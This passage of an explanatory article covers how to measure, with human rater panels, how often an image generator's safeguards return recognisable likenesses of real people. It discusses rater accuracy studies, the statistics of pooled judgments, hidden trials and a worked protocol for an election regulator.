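Individual scores varied widely. Each of the three groups of face specialists included someone who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included someone with a perfect score. Examiners seldom made confident mistakes. They gave the highest "same person" rating to 0.9% of different-person pairs and the lowest rating to 1.8% of same-person pairs.

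Phillips and colleagues also tested four face-recognition programs. The oldest, from 2015, had an AUC of 0.68, the same as the median student, and the newest, from 2017, had an AUC of 0.96. The researchers rescaled the newest program's scores and averaged them with a single examiner's ratings, which gave a median AUC of 1.0, better than two examiners together. Adding the oldest program to an examiner made no difference, so software helps only if it is accurate enough.

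Towler and colleagues later confirmed that people and software together nearly always beat people alone. One reason may be that they make different mistakes. When two faces belonged to different people, the more alike they looked to humans, the lower the software tended to rate their similarity, though the test had only seven such pairs. An evaluator can't count on this advantage when the filter being tested is face-recognition software, because the software used alongside the human raters may make the same mistakes as the filter.

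In the study by Phillips and colleagues, students had much less time than the other groups, so the gap between students and experts is not purely one of skill. Ramon and Vowels object that the study's super-recognisers could have qualified through any one of several tests. A perfect AUC on 20 pairs is also limited evidence of accuracy, because a judge who wrongly accepts one lookalike in twelve would still get all eight different-person pairs right about half the time.

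Ordinary people benefit from pooling too. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, the average AUC rose from 0.873 for one unselected student to 0.941 for three. Three students with high screening scores reached 0.963. The gains levelled off beyond eight people.

### Why a bigger panel stops helping

Suppose five raters each label 80% of pictures correctly and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

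10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If five raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But raters tend to misjudge the same faces. Suppose instead that each rater is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the pictures and 40% of the time on the rest, which are deceptive lookalikes. Each rater is still 80% accurate overall, but the majority of five is right only 86% of the time. With 101 raters, accuracy falls to about 80%, because the majority is right about nearly all the easy pictures and wrong about nearly all the deceptive ones.

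The same thing happens to averaged ratings. If each rater's error has variance σ² and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of an average over n raters is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

With ρ = 0.3, five raters cut the variance to 44% of a single rater's and eight cut it to 39%, but no number of raters can cut it below 30%. The students' gains levelled off at eight, which would fit a correlation of roughly this size.

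Averaging does not reduce a bias that every rater shares. If all the raters add one point to every rating because generated faces look alike to them, the average is also one point too high. This doesn't change the AUC, which depends only on the order of the ratings. A panel that gave every true likeness +3 and every lookalike +1 would have a perfect AUC of 1.0, even though both ratings are on the "same person" side of the scale.

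Pooling judgments can cancel opposite biases. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, some teams of three did consistently better than their members' individual scores predicted. This advantage disappeared when the researchers scored performance with d′, which ignores response bias. They suspect that these teams combined people who said "match" too readily with people who said it too rarely.

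Pooling raters' judgments can greatly improve an evaluator's estimate and still leave it too inaccurate to use. In the earlier example, the filter's true leak rate was 0.5%, but single strangers with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% reported 9.2%. If five such strangers made independent errors, their majority would wrongly accept about 76 of the 8,820 harmless pictures that got past the filter and recognise about 47 of the 50 real leaks, for a total of 123 reported leaks in 10,000 pictures, or 1.2%. If one harmless picture in twenty were a lookalike that each rater accepted 60% of the time, and the overall false-alarm rate stayed the same, the majority would report 3.8%.

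Raters should answer alone before anyone discusses a picture, so that one confident person doesn't sway the rest. The forensic laboratories that reached 97.4% answered as teams, but averaging the separate ratings of two or three experts worked about as well.

### Asking an easier question

Showing raters several photos of a person together, taken in different years and from different angles, can prevent some mistakes before labels are pooled, because it gives strangers some idea of how the face varies. A single photo is a poor guide to a face. Gentry describes an experiment in which people compared a target with three different identity cards of the same person. They matched the cards correctly 57% of the time, and fewer than 40% of participants matched all three. A rater's answer might therefore depend on which card they saw.

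Ratings on a scale are more useful than yes-or-no answers because the evaluator can average them, set the cut-off afterwards to suit the purpose of the test, and see which pictures are borderline. The scale should include an "inconclusive" option, as the forensic scales do. But raters use scales differently, so the evaluator needs some pictures with known answers to find out what each rater's numbers mean.

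Many online studies include checks that only measure attention, so a careful rater with no talent for faces would pass them. Gray and colleagues occasionally showed an object such as a chair and told participants not to respond to it. In their first experiment, they excluded 27 of 90 super-recognisers and 26 of 149 controls for failing too many of these checks, so being good with faces doesn't guarantee attention.

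Hidden trials with known answers measure both attention and ability. The evaluator mixes in pictures of the person and pictures of lookalikes, made to resemble the test pictures, and calculates each rater's sensitivity and specificity from their responses. These trials should run through the whole session, since people get worse as they do more of them. In one experiment that Gentry describes, accuracy on different-person pairs fell to 51% after 1,000 trials.

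The lookalikes have to be hard to tell from the target, or the raters will seem better than they are. The Berlin police tests use faces that a recognition program had wrongly matched to the target, which favours people who avoid the software's mistakes. But faces that confuse software may not be the ones that confuse people, so it is safer to use some lookalikes chosen by software and some chosen by human viewers.

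Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many trials. If a rater's true specificity is 90%, an estimate based on 50 lookalikes has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Even if a panel makes no mistakes on 400 lookalikes, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.75%. A 1% leak rate would require a false-alarm rate below roughly 0.1%, and to show that, the panel would have to judge about 3,000 lookalikes without a mistake. Having a second panel check every picture the first panel flags usually takes less work.

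### Recruiting people who know the face

Raters who know the people in the test can avoid many of the errors described so far. The evaluator should test this knowledge by having raters identify the people in real photos before showing them any generated ones. Asking raters how well they know someone is not enough. Robertson and colleagues had participants rate their familiarity with 30 celebrities from 1 to 10. Super-recognisers rated 70% of the faces 8 or higher, while students rated 37% that high. The gap may partly reflect real knowledge and partly differences in how the groups used the scale.

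Raters who are familiar with the faces still need hidden trials. Robertson and colleagues asked participants to tell celebrities from professional lookalikes in pictures 30 pixels wide. Students were right 73% of the time with faces they knew very well and 67% of the time with less familiar faces. Super-recognisers scored 93% and 80%. Natural ability made more difference than familiarity at this resolution, so small faces in crowd scenes may need raters who have both.

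For private individuals, the practical substitute is to generate harmless portraits of consenting volunteers and have their friends judge the images. The friends will expect to see the volunteer, so the evaluator should mix in portraits of similar-looking strangers and include some sets that show nobody they know. Volunteers need to be able to withdraw and have their pictures deleted. The results will apply best to systems that work from an uploaded photo, because a generator that wasn't trained on pictures of the volunteers can't draw them from their names.

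Sexual or violent pictures can also distress the raters who have to see them. Software can crop a picture to the head before anyone looks at it, which protects the rater and the person depicted. The rater then loses clues such as a tattoo or a familiar room, so the test measures recognition from the face alone. If those clues matter, it is better to show the full picture to a few trained reviewers with support than to a large crowd.

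### A worked protocol

Suppose a British election regulator wants to know how often an image service, with its safeguards on, returns a recognisable picture of a politician requested by name. The regulator makes 2,000 requests, 20 for each of 100 politicians.

1. Define a likeness before collecting any pictures. Here, a picture counts if at least half of the British adults who know the politician's face would name him or her from the head alone.
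2. Ask candidates to name two real photos each of 300 public figures, including the 100 politicians. A candidate knows a politician only if both answers are right. Wait a week before the test, so that the names are less fresh. Recruit until 20 people know each politician, including people from the politician's own ethnic group, and list any politician for whom this fails as untested.
3. Show each cropped picture to five people who know the requested politician, without the prompt. Ask "Who is this, if anyone you know?" and how sure they are. Decide beforehand how sure a rater must be for the answer to count.
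4. Make one trial in five a hidden one. Use real photos of the politicians and generated pictures, including lookalikes, for which 30 other people who know the politicians have already settled the answer.
5. Send every picture that at least two of the five recognised to 15 new raters who know the politician, and let their majority decide. Send them a random sample of the other pictures too, to find out what the first five missed.

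Suppose, as an invented example, that the service receives 2,000 requests, returns 1,400 pictures and refuses the rest. The first raters flag 60 pictures as likenesses, and the second panels confirm 38. The second panels also check a sample of 200 from the remaining 1,340 and find one likeness, which suggests about seven in all were missed. The estimate is then 45 likenesses from 2,000 requests, or 2.2%. The number missed is very uncertain because it is based on one likeness in a sample of 200. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1.9% to 3.7%, before allowing for the second panels' own mistakes.

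Rating takes about 35 hours of people's time at ten seconds a picture, but finding the raters takes much longer. If only one candidate rater in ten can name the least-known politician, the regulator needs 200 candidate raters, who will spend a total of about 167 hours on the naming test at five seconds a photo. Dropping the obscure politicians would save most of that time, but the regulator would then learn little about the people whom a fame-based filter is most likely to miss.

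When the regulator publishes the result, it should disclose:

- the definition of likeness, the exact question, and whether raters saw a prompt, caption or reference photo
- how many raters took part, where they came from, their ages and ethnic groups, and how it selected, trained and paid them
- which of the people in the test each rater knew, how it checked this, and whom it left out because too few raters knew them
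- how many people judged each picture, whether they answered alone, and how it combined their answers
- how it chose the hidden trials, and the panel's sensitivity and specificity on them, with margins of error and separate figures for each demographic group
- how many raters or answers it excluded, and why
- the individual ratings, without the raters' names, so that others can apply a different cut-off
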